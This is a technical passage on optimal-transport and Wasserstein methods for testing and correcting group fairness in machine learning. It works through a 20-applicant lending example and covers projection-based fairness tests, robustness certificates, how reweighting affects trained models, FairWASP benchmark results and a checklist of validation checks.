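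A correction smaller than the noise can still do harm. It deliberately pushes approval rates in one direction, which random error does not do, and it can concentrate on a few people. In data with many features, the halves are also so far apart that almost any correction passes. Comparing a correction with the noise is therefore more useful for flagging one that is clearly too large than for approving one that looks small.

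### Testing whether chance explains the gap

If the data are no further from fairness than a sample from a fair population would be, correcting them to exact parity partly adjusts for sampling noise.

Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, turned this into a hypothesis test for a trained classifier. They measure the Wasserstein distance from the sample to the nearest distribution under which the classifier would be fair. A fair population has a distance of zero, but a sample from it usually doesn't, so the test rejects fairness only if the distance is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The nearest fair distribution also shows which small changes to the data would have made the classifier fair.

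The test assigns an infinite ground cost to changing group or outcome, so only features can move. Its projection therefore differs from FairWASP's, which moves weight from one recorded outcome to another.

Taskesen and colleagues compare average predicted probabilities, because yes-or-no decisions jump at the cut-off and complicate the mathematics. Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, solved the problem for the decisions themselves. Let $d(x_i)$ be the distance from record i to the nearest point where the classifier would decide the other way, and let $p_i$ be the share of the record that moves there. The projection distance is then

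$$\min_{0\le p_i\le 1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\, d(x_i),$$

subject to the fairness criterion holding after the moves. This is a linear program. With a single criterion, sorting the records by how much fairness each one buys per unit of distance is enough to solve it, and all the method needs to know about the classifier is its decisions and the distances $d(x_i)$.

The test statistic is N times this distance. If the classifier is fair, the statistic approaches a constant times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal. For demographic parity between two groups of equal size, Si and colleagues' general formula simplifies to

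$$\frac{r(1-r)}{2f}\,\chi^2_1,$$

where r is the common approval rate and f is the density of records at the cut-off.

Suppose the 20 applicants are a random sample from a large pool, and the classifier is the lender's own rule with the cut-off at 7.5. The way to reach parity with the least total movement is to move the scores 8 and 9 in group A below the cut-off and the scores 7 and 6 in group B above it. The least-distance correction removes the weight from these same four people's records. Their distances from the cut-off are 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the projection distance is 4/20 = 0.2 and the statistic is 4.0.

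Four of the 20 scores lie within one point of the cut-off, a range two points wide, so f is about 0.1. With r = 0.4, the constant is 0.24/0.2 = 1.2. A chi-squared variable exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases, so the threshold is 1.2 × 3.84 = 4.6, and the test doesn't reject fairness. A gap of 0.4 between two groups of ten could be due to chance (p = 0.07). An ordinary comparison of two proportions gives the same p-value.

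This is weak evidence that the rule is fair, because a test with ten people per group can detect only a very large gap. With 200 applicants and the same pattern, the distance would still be 0.2, but the statistic would be 40, above the threshold, which would still be 4.6.

### Why the projection distance shrinks faster

The distance from a sample to its population shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, but the distance to the nearest fair distribution doesn't shrink more slowly as features are added, because a projection has to close only the gap, which is a single number. Si and colleagues show that if the classifier is fair, about √N records need to cross the cut-off, and each is only about 1/√N away from it. Averaged over all N records, the distance is about 1/N.

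When the fairness test uses average probabilities, which change smoothly, the smallest repair instead moves every record by about 1/√N. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021), which uses a fairness test as a worked example, likewise gives a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

A fairness test can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it compares predicted probabilities or decisions. Si and colleagues trained logistic regressions on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. A strong penalty pulls every predicted probability towards 0.5, so the groups' average probabilities become nearly equal and the classifier looks fair by that measure. But people at 0.51 and 0.49 still get different decisions, and the test on decisions kept rejecting fairness even under strong penalties.

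### How well the test works

Si and colleagues simulated data for which a classifier was exactly fair and ran the test 2,000 times at each sample size to check its error rate. A test at the 5% level should wrongly reject fairness in 5% of runs. It did so in 22.6% of runs with 30 records, 5.4% with 100, and 4.3% to 4.6% with 500 to 2,000. The chi-squared limit is therefore unreliable for a few dozen records, and the lender's 20 are only enough to illustrate the method.

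They also compared an ordinary support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, with one trained under a fairness constraint using Donini and colleagues' method. The criterion was equal opportunity, which requires that people whose true outcome is favourable be equally likely to get a favourable prediction in every group. The table shows how often two tests rejected the hypothesis of fairness over 1,000 random splits of each dataset. One of them, Welch's test, is a standard way to compare two averages.

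| Dataset | Ordinary, projection test | Ordinary, Welch's test | Constrained, projection test | Constrained, Welch's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 68.4% | 76.1% | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| Drug use | 30.1% | 35.5% | 21.6% | 23.0% |

The two tests largely agree, so for a single criterion the transport-based test adds little power. However, it can test several criteria jointly, such as the two halves of equalised odds, and it identifies the records responsible. Si and colleagues also give a version that allows a tolerance, which suits a team that does not aim for exact parity. Its threshold is conservative, so in large samples it rejects a classifier within the tolerance at most 5% of the time. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) adds a measure of usefulness to the projection, so that each record's best shift depends on its effect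 on both usefulness and disparity.

### Regression and the least perturbation

*Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) extends the test to models that predict a number, such as a grade or a price. Its main criterion is that the average prediction, or the average error, must be the same in both groups. The statistic, N times the squared projection distance, again approaches a multiple of a chi-squared variable.

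For linear regression and equal average predictions, their formula for the squared distance simplifies to

$$T = \frac{\pi_A\,\pi_B\,g^2}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2},$$

where g is the gap between the average predictions, β is the vector of regression coefficients, and π_A and π_B are the groups' shares. If the lender's score is itself the prediction, g is 4 and β is 1, so T is 0.25 × 16 = 4 and the distance is 2 points. Total repair moved each applicant's score by the same amount.

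The statistic is 20 × 4 = 80. The scores have a variance of 8.25 within each group, which puts the 5% threshold at 8.25 × 3.84, or about 32. So the test finds a clear difference in scores among the same 20 people whose approvals it couldn't tell apart from chance, since a yes-or-no decision discards most of the information in a score. (The shortcut that the paper prints for estimating the threshold squares the predictions without first subtracting an average, as the general formula does. Anyone using it should centre the predictions within each group.)

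In simulations, the projection test took 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 35.9 for a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see what differences arise by chance. The two had similar power with more than about 130 records, and the permutation test did slightly better with fewer. Li and colleagues applied their test to predicted grades in Portuguese schools. Girls' and boys' predicted grades differed significantly in all six models for Portuguese, but in none for mathematics. One of the significant differences was only 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 20, while a difference of 0.17 in mathematics was not significant. A small p-value alone therefore does not justify a large correction.

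The projection also yields a correction. For linear regression, it shifts every record in a group by the same amount along β, and a setting η between 0 and 1 determines how much of the gap it removes. With η = 0.5, the lender's group A would lose one point each and group B would gain one, which halves the gap in average scores and moves the data half as far as a full correction would. The distance grows in proportion to the share of the gap removed, whereas with weights, removing the second half of a gap requires a larger change than removing the first.

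Li and colleagues use these shifts to explain why a model predicts different house prices in more and less polluted parts of Boston. They rank each feature by its shift times the size of its coefficient, and the share of lower-status residents ranks first by a wide margin. But the shift is proportional to the coefficient, so the ranking only reflects the squared coefficients. The same model would give the same ranking however the city was divided, so the ranking can't show which features make the polluted areas different.

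### Certifying fairness for every nearby distribution

A projection measures how far the data are from fairness. Ehyaei and colleagues ask the reverse: how unfair could a classifier be on any distribution within a given distance δ of the data? They call a classifier ε-Wasserstein distributionally fair if

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\delta} |F(Q)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where P̂ is the sample and F(Q) is the classifier's disparity on distribution Q, such as its gap in approval rates. Their motivation is that disparities measured on one sample are fragile. They repeatedly drew 1,000 records from standard datasets and recomputed the disparity, and it varied widely even when the classifier stayed the same.

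For the lender's cut-off at 7.5, the worst case moves the scores nearest to it in the wrong direction. A radius of δ = 0.05 allows enough movement to lift group A's 7 above the cut-off and push group B's 8 below it, which raises the gap from 0.4 to 0.6. With δ = 0.20, the gap reaches 0.8. The extra gap grows roughly with the square root of the radius, because the closest records need to move very little to cross the cut-off. A team that wants to halve the extra gap in its certificate therefore has to cut the radius to a quarter.

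The choice of radius is therefore critical. Ehyaei and colleagues prove finite-sample guarantees that connect the ball around the sample to the population. If a team instead made the ball large enough to contain the population, the slow rate $n^{-1/d}$ would apply again, and with many features the certificate could allow almost any gap.

Their ground cost also rules out changes to group or outcome, so the recorded approval rates are the same throughout the ball. Such a certificate can cover drift in applicants' scores but not the lender's corrections, because those corrections change the approval rates.

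## Testing the trained model for accuracy and fairness

A dataset can satisfy demographic parity while a model trained on it does not. Among the 20 applicants, the rule "approve at 8 or above" reproduces every recorded decision. It still does so after reweighing and after the least-distance correction, because both change only how much each decision counts and leave the decisions themselves unchanged. Training a model to be simple and accurate is therefore likely to produce this rule on all three versions of the data, and the rule approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B.

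A test on the corrected data would miss the problem. Under either set of weights, people who scored 8 or more account for 40% of each group's total weight, so the rule seems to approve both groups equally, but future applicants won't be weighted.

### How errors create a gap

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, give an exact relation between the gap in a dataset and the gap in a classifier's predictions on it. Let $e_d$ be the share of group d that the classifier wrongly approves, minus the share that it wrongly refuses. Then

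$$\text{gap in predictions} = \text{gap in recorded outcomes} + (e_A - e_B).$$

A classifier that makes no errors inherits the data's gap. One that makes errors can have a larger or smaller gap.

Suppose the lender's team changes outcomes instead of weights. It turns the approvals at scores 8 and 9 in group A into refusals, and the refusals at 6 and 7 in group B into approvals, so both groups have an approval rate of 0.4. A model that uses only scores can't fit these outcomes, because the two groups now have opposite outcomes at every score from 6 to 9. Every cut-off makes at least four errors, and a cut-off of 8 makes exactly four. It wrongly approves two people in A and wrongly refuses two in B, so $e_A$ is 0.2, $e_B$ is −0.2, and the gap in predictions is 0.4 again.

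*An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an even smaller example, with two women and two men. One woman and one man have the favourable outcome, so the data are fair. The only feature is a performance rating, which is high for the successful woman and low for everybody else. A model that relies on the rating predicts success for half the women and none of the men.

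Liu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that once a model makes errors, its disparity is independent of the disparity in the data. By the relation above, the two disparities can't differ by more than the sum of the groups' error rates, so if a model is wrong about 5% of each group, its disparity is within ten percentage points of the data's. A low overall error rate doesn't guarantee that they are close, because a model could be wrong about everybody in a group that makes up 1% of the data and still be right 99% of the time.

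Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated population based on the Adult census records, in which the rates of high income for men and women differed by 0.13. They drew samples of 500 to 10,000 people and changed recorded outcomes until almost no gap remained. Decision trees trained on these samples still had a gap of 0.06 to 0.07 on the full population. Randomly flipping some of the trees' predictions to balance the errors between men and women reduced the gap to less than 0.02.

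When they repaired the features instead, the gap was still 0.09 to 0.11 after the same balancing step, because the trees were then applied to people whose features had not been repaired. Zhang and colleagues therefore extend their guarantee to new applicants only for corrections that change outcomes alone. The guarantee does not cover weights, because they change the mix of features within each group.

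### What a smaller movement leaves behind

The mean scores of the lender's two groups differ by 4.0 points in the original data, 3.4 after the least-distance correction, and 2.0 after reweighing. The least-distance correction moves the data less than reweighing but leaves more of this difference, which a model that relies on scores can learn.

We can see how much this matters by fitting a linear model to the outcomes by weighted least squares, once with only the score as input and once with both score and group. The table shows the difference between the groups' average predictions.

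| Training data | Score only, on the weighted data | Score only, on the 20 applicants | Score and group, on the weighted data | Score and group, on the 20 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reweighing | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Least distance | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.09 |

When the model uses scores alone, reweighing looks better only when tested on the weighted data, as expected from the mean scores. Among the 20 applicants themselves, the two groups' mean scores differ by 4.0 whatever weights the team used in training, so the gap in their predictions is always four times the slope of the line. Reweighing makes the line slightly steeper and the gap slightly worse, while the least-distance correction barely changes either.

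If the model may also use group, the least-distance correction does much better. The line can then lower its predictions for A and raise them for B until the averages match on the weighted data. Part of the gap returns when the model is applied to the real applicants, in proportion to how far the weights shifted the mean scores. The shift is 0.6 points for the least-distance correction and 2.0 for reweighing, which explains most of the difference between 0.09 and 0.28. However, a lender may not be allowed to use group in its decisions.

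### A bound on the change in the gap

The same reasoning gives a bound for any model whose predictions change gradually. Let $G_p(f)$ be the difference between the groups' average predictions on the original data, and $G_q(f)$ the difference on the corrected data. Let $W_A$ be the W1 distance between group A's original and corrected records, with the group's total mass set to 1 in both, and define $W_B$ the same way. If f has Lipschitz constant L, duality limits the change in group A's average to $L\,W_A$ and the change in group B's to $L\,W_B$. In the worst case the two averages move in opposite directions, so

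$$|G_p(f) - G_q(f)| \le L\,(W_A + W_B).$$

L only has to cover differences between people in the same group, so the model may treat the groups very differently without weakening the bound.

If mass moves only within groups, W1 for the whole dataset is the average of $W_A$ and $W_B$, weighted by the groups' shares. The sum $W_A + W_B$ is then at most W1 divided by the smaller group's share. The lender's groups are equal in size, so the sum is twice W1. This makes the sum 1.0 for the least-distance correction and 2.4 for reweighing. With L = 0.1, a model with no gap on the corrected data has a gap among the real applicants of at most 0.10 for the least-distance correction and 0.24 for reweighing.

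We can tighten this bound by leaving changes to outcomes out of the distance, because a prediction doesn't depend on the recorded outcome. The sums then fall to 0.6 and 2.0. Multiplying them by 0.147 and 0.140, the slopes of the two lines that use group, gives the gaps in the table, 0.09 and 0.28.

A yes-or-no rule can jump between neighbouring scores, so the limit on its gap has to use total variation distance instead of W1. The gap changes by at most the sum of the total variation distances between the original and corrected data in the two groups. Both corrections move a fifth of each group's mass, so the limit is 0.4 for both. The cut-off at 8 reaches this limit, with a gap of 0 on the corrected data and 0.4 on the original. For hard cut-offs, the smaller W1 therefore does not reduce the worst-case change in the gap.

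The bound also doesn't make the gap on the corrected data small. Total repair ensures a small gap by removing all information about group from the features. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that this is more than most uses require, because a model's predictions can't depend on group more strongly than its features do and may depend on it much less. They instead penalise the dependence on group in one model's predictions while learning how to transform the data, then look for conditions under which other people's models will also be fair. They know of no earlier work that gave such conditions for data corrected with a prediction task in mind.

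### Weights in models that fit the data perfectly

Weights affect which training errors a model avoids when it can't avoid them all. A large neural network can often fit every training record, so there are no training errors to trade off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions agreed on the label of a test image, while networks with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed only 78% of the time. Each weighted version's answer was a majority vote of nine networks, which somewhat favors the first figure. The weights also had little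 effect when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label.

The theory behind this comes from simpler models. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, logistic regression without a penalty on large coefficients gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin on either side. That boundary depends on where the nearest records lie, not on how much weight each one is given. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends the analysis to deep networks.

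Unlike reweighing, deleting records can change which records are nearest to the boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from one class clearly changed the predictions, and that weighting the remaining images did not cancel the effect. This could favour the least-distance correction, which deletes borderline records. Suppose a model has a separate cut-off for each of the lender's groups, midway between the highest refused score and the lowest approved one. After reweighing, both cut-offs stay at 7.5 and the gap stays at 0.4. The least-distance correction moves the cut-offs to 8.5 in A and 6.5 in B, so the model approves five people in A and three in B, and the gap falls to 0.2. Preferential sampling deletes the same four records, so it has the same effect.

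Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights still help early in training. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and only ten each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training ends at the same solution with or without weights, which change only the order of learning. The same mechanism probably applies to a fairness correction, although it weights combinations of group and outcome rather than classes.

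The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton note that people typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, while its predictions took over 100 passes to settle under the more extreme weights. A penalty on large weights inside the model (L2 regularisation) also preserves some of the effect, but dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, does not. The strength of the fairness correction then depends on the penalty or the stopping time, which people usually choose for other reasons. Smaller models have less of this problem. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting for data that the model can't separate, and cites earlier findings that weighting affects larger models less.

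### FairWASP's results

Xiong and colleagues tested FairWASP on four standard datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Sensitive attribute | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | About 49,000 people | Sex | Income above $50,000 |
| Drug | 1,885 people | Sex | Whether the person has ever used cannabis |
| Communities and Crime | About 2,000 communities | Whether the Black share of the population is above the median | Violent crime above average |
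| German Credit | 1,000 people | Sex | Credit approval |

For each dataset, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 nodes on ten random splits. They compared FairWASP and FairWASP-PW with training on the uncorrected data and with four other corrections: reweighing, Feldman and colleagues' repair of each feature, Calmon and colleagues' random alteration of records, and Zemel and colleagues' 2013 replacement of each record with a code meant to hide the group. They used Calmon and colleagues' method only on Adult, for which a suitably simplified dataset and settings were already available.

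Xiong and colleagues plot AUC against disparity, the difference between the groups' average predictions. Both versions of FairWASP usually had one of the best trade-offs. Their AUC was often close to that of a model trained on the uncorrected data, with much lower disparity. The researchers also report that FairWASP was consistently on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method had both a higher AUC and a lower disparity.

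Being on the frontier is a fairly weak test. FairWASP had five chances to reach it, one for each tolerance, while reweighing had one. As in the coreset experiments, some networks gave everybody the same prediction, especially on German Credit. Such a network is useless, but its disparity of zero can still put it on the frontier. Averaging over ten splits mixes these networks with useful ones, which makes the method look fairer.

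Training also stopped early, once validation loss had not improved for ten passes. This is sensible, but weights have the most effect when training stops early, so the results may not carry over to larger networks trained until they fit every record.

None of these comparisons shows whether the smaller distance caused the better results. FairWASP moves the data less than reweighing does, but it also deletes records, concentrates on borderline cases and allows a choice of tolerance. Any of these differences could explain an advantage.

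A more direct test would change W1 while keeping the approval rates, total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence the same. For the 20 applicants, a team could take the least-distance correction and delete group B's refused applicants with scores 0 and 1 instead of those with scores 6 and 7, which would raise W1 from 0.5 to 1.1. Training the same model on a large dataset corrected in both ways, over many splits, would show how the extra distance affects the model's accuracy and fairness. The two versions would still differ in which records are borderline, so the team should also compare several corrections at intermediate distances.

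### Other comparisons of pre-processing methods

*FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2025) reports Wasserstein distance alongside the accuracy and disparity of trained models. The method replaces feature values that make a model's prediction sensitive to group with values from a similar person in the other group. It had the smallest Wasserstein distance in all seven comparisons with two other corrections, and the smallest gap in predictions in five of them. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, it reduced the gap from 0.181 to 0.156 and accuracy from 87.2% to 86.9%.

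In the other two comparisons, feature repair moved the data much further than FairSHAP and achieved a smaller gap. On the COMPAS data, again with sex as the sensitive attribute, repair had a distance of 0.039 and a gap of 0.116, compared with 0.003 and 0.133 for FairSHAP. So the method that moves the data least does not always produce the fairest model. The methods also change different parts of the data, so these results can't isolate the effect of distance either.

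*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents FairPrep, a benchmark specifically for pre-processing that measures fairness both in the corrected data and in models trained on that data. The table shows the difference between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes in the data.

| Correction | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.195 | 0.135 | 0.075 |
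| Reweighing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zemel and colleagues' codes | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Feature repair | 0.195 | 0.135 | 0.075 |
| Calmon and colleagues' method | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.052 |

The low figures for Zemel and colleagues' method are misleading. On German Credit it gave all 1,000 people the favourable outcome, and on COMPAS it cut the number of favourable outcomes from 2,795 to 161. Oldfield and colleagues rightly warn that such data may be unusable. But their conclusion that feature repair is insufficient by itself doesn't follow from this table. Repair isn't meant to change recorded outcomes, so testing whether it succeeded requires a trained model.

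The paper shows trained-model results only for logistic regression on the Adult dataset, with and without reweighing. As the cut-off for a favourable prediction moved from 0.01 to 0.99, most measures of disparity stayed closer to zero with reweighing. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for positive and negative cases, was similar with and without it. The benchmark doesn't include FairWASP.

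Reweighing did less well in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), which used data with deliberately added biases. It improved fairness slightly in most scenarios, but made the classifier trained in a single batch less accurate in every scenario.

### A loss that overall accuracy hides

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated medical-style data in which every recorded outcome was correct. They drew 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six conditions, applied Kamiran and Calders's weights to the training portion of each, and tested six kinds of classifier on unweighted records.

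The worst results were for a minority that made up 20% of the population and had a higher prevalence of the condition (13.5%, compared with 10% in the majority). With logistic regression, reweighting raised the minority's miss rate, the share of true cases the model failed to identify, from 30.7% to 36.8%. That is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but 74% of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority.

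Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier. This is possible because people whose predicted probability is near the 0.5 cut-off are about as likely to be cases as not, so a small shift in their predictions adds about as many false alarms as it removes missed cases.

The minority loses most because the weights pull both groups towards the overall prevalence, which is closer to the majority's. For a correctly specified logistic regression that includes group, Ionescu and colleagues show that reweighting shifts the predicted log-odds of group d by

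$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} - \ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid d)}{P(Y=0\mid d)}.$$

The overall prevalence here is 10.7%, so the shift is −0.26 for the minority group. When the higher-prevalence group was the majority, the shift was only −0.07 and that group's miss rate rose by 2 points instead of 6.

Reweighting also only halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1, even though the weighted training data had exact parity. At least part of the reason is that the people in the test had no weights, which is also why the lender's lines were straight.

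Reweighting did not always harm such a group in the simulations. When the minority had the lower prevalence, its miss rate fell by 11 points. If the records undercount a group's true cases, perhaps because fewer of its members get screened, raising its predictions may correct an error. Ionescu and colleagues did not test least-distance weights, but the same imbalance seems likely when FairWASP uses the overall rate as its target. In this example, the minority's rate would have to fall by 2.8 points and the majority's rise by only 0.7.

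### Checks to run

The team should set aside test records before correcting the data, and compute weights from the training records alone. If it duplicates records before splitting the data, copies of the same record can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model will look more accurate than it is.

The test set also has to be large enough. With 100 test records in each group and approval rates near 0.4, the standard error of the gap is about 0.07, so a measured gap of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

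| Check | What failure looks like | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare approval rates on weighted and unweighted test records | The groups match on weighted records but not on unweighted ones | The weights hide a rule such as the cut-off at 8 |
| Train with and without weights, using several random seeds | The weights change predictions no more than a new seed does | The model fits every training record |
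| Look at the AUC and the spread of predictions in each run | AUC is near 0.5 and disparity is near zero | The model gives everybody the same prediction |
| Compare miss rates and false alarms by group | Overall accuracy is steady, but one group's miss rate rises | The correction has shifted errors onto that group |
| Measure the gap in decisions at the cut-off in use and at nearby ones | Average predictions match, but approval rates differ | Many people lie close to the cut-off |
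| Remove the most heavily weighted records one at a time and retrain | Approvals change noticeably | A few people carry too much weight |
| Repeat the test with no correction and with ordinary reweighing | Differences between methods are no larger than differences between splits | The least-distance weights add little for this model |

Some of these failures have simple remedies, such as stopping training earlier when the weights have lost their effect, or capping the weights when a few people dominate. The first failure is harder to fix. The lender would approve four more applicants in group A than in group B at any cut-off from 4 to 10, so weights can't close the gap in a model that applies the same cut-off to everybody. The team would have to repair the scores, let the model use group membership where the law permits it, or accept the gap.
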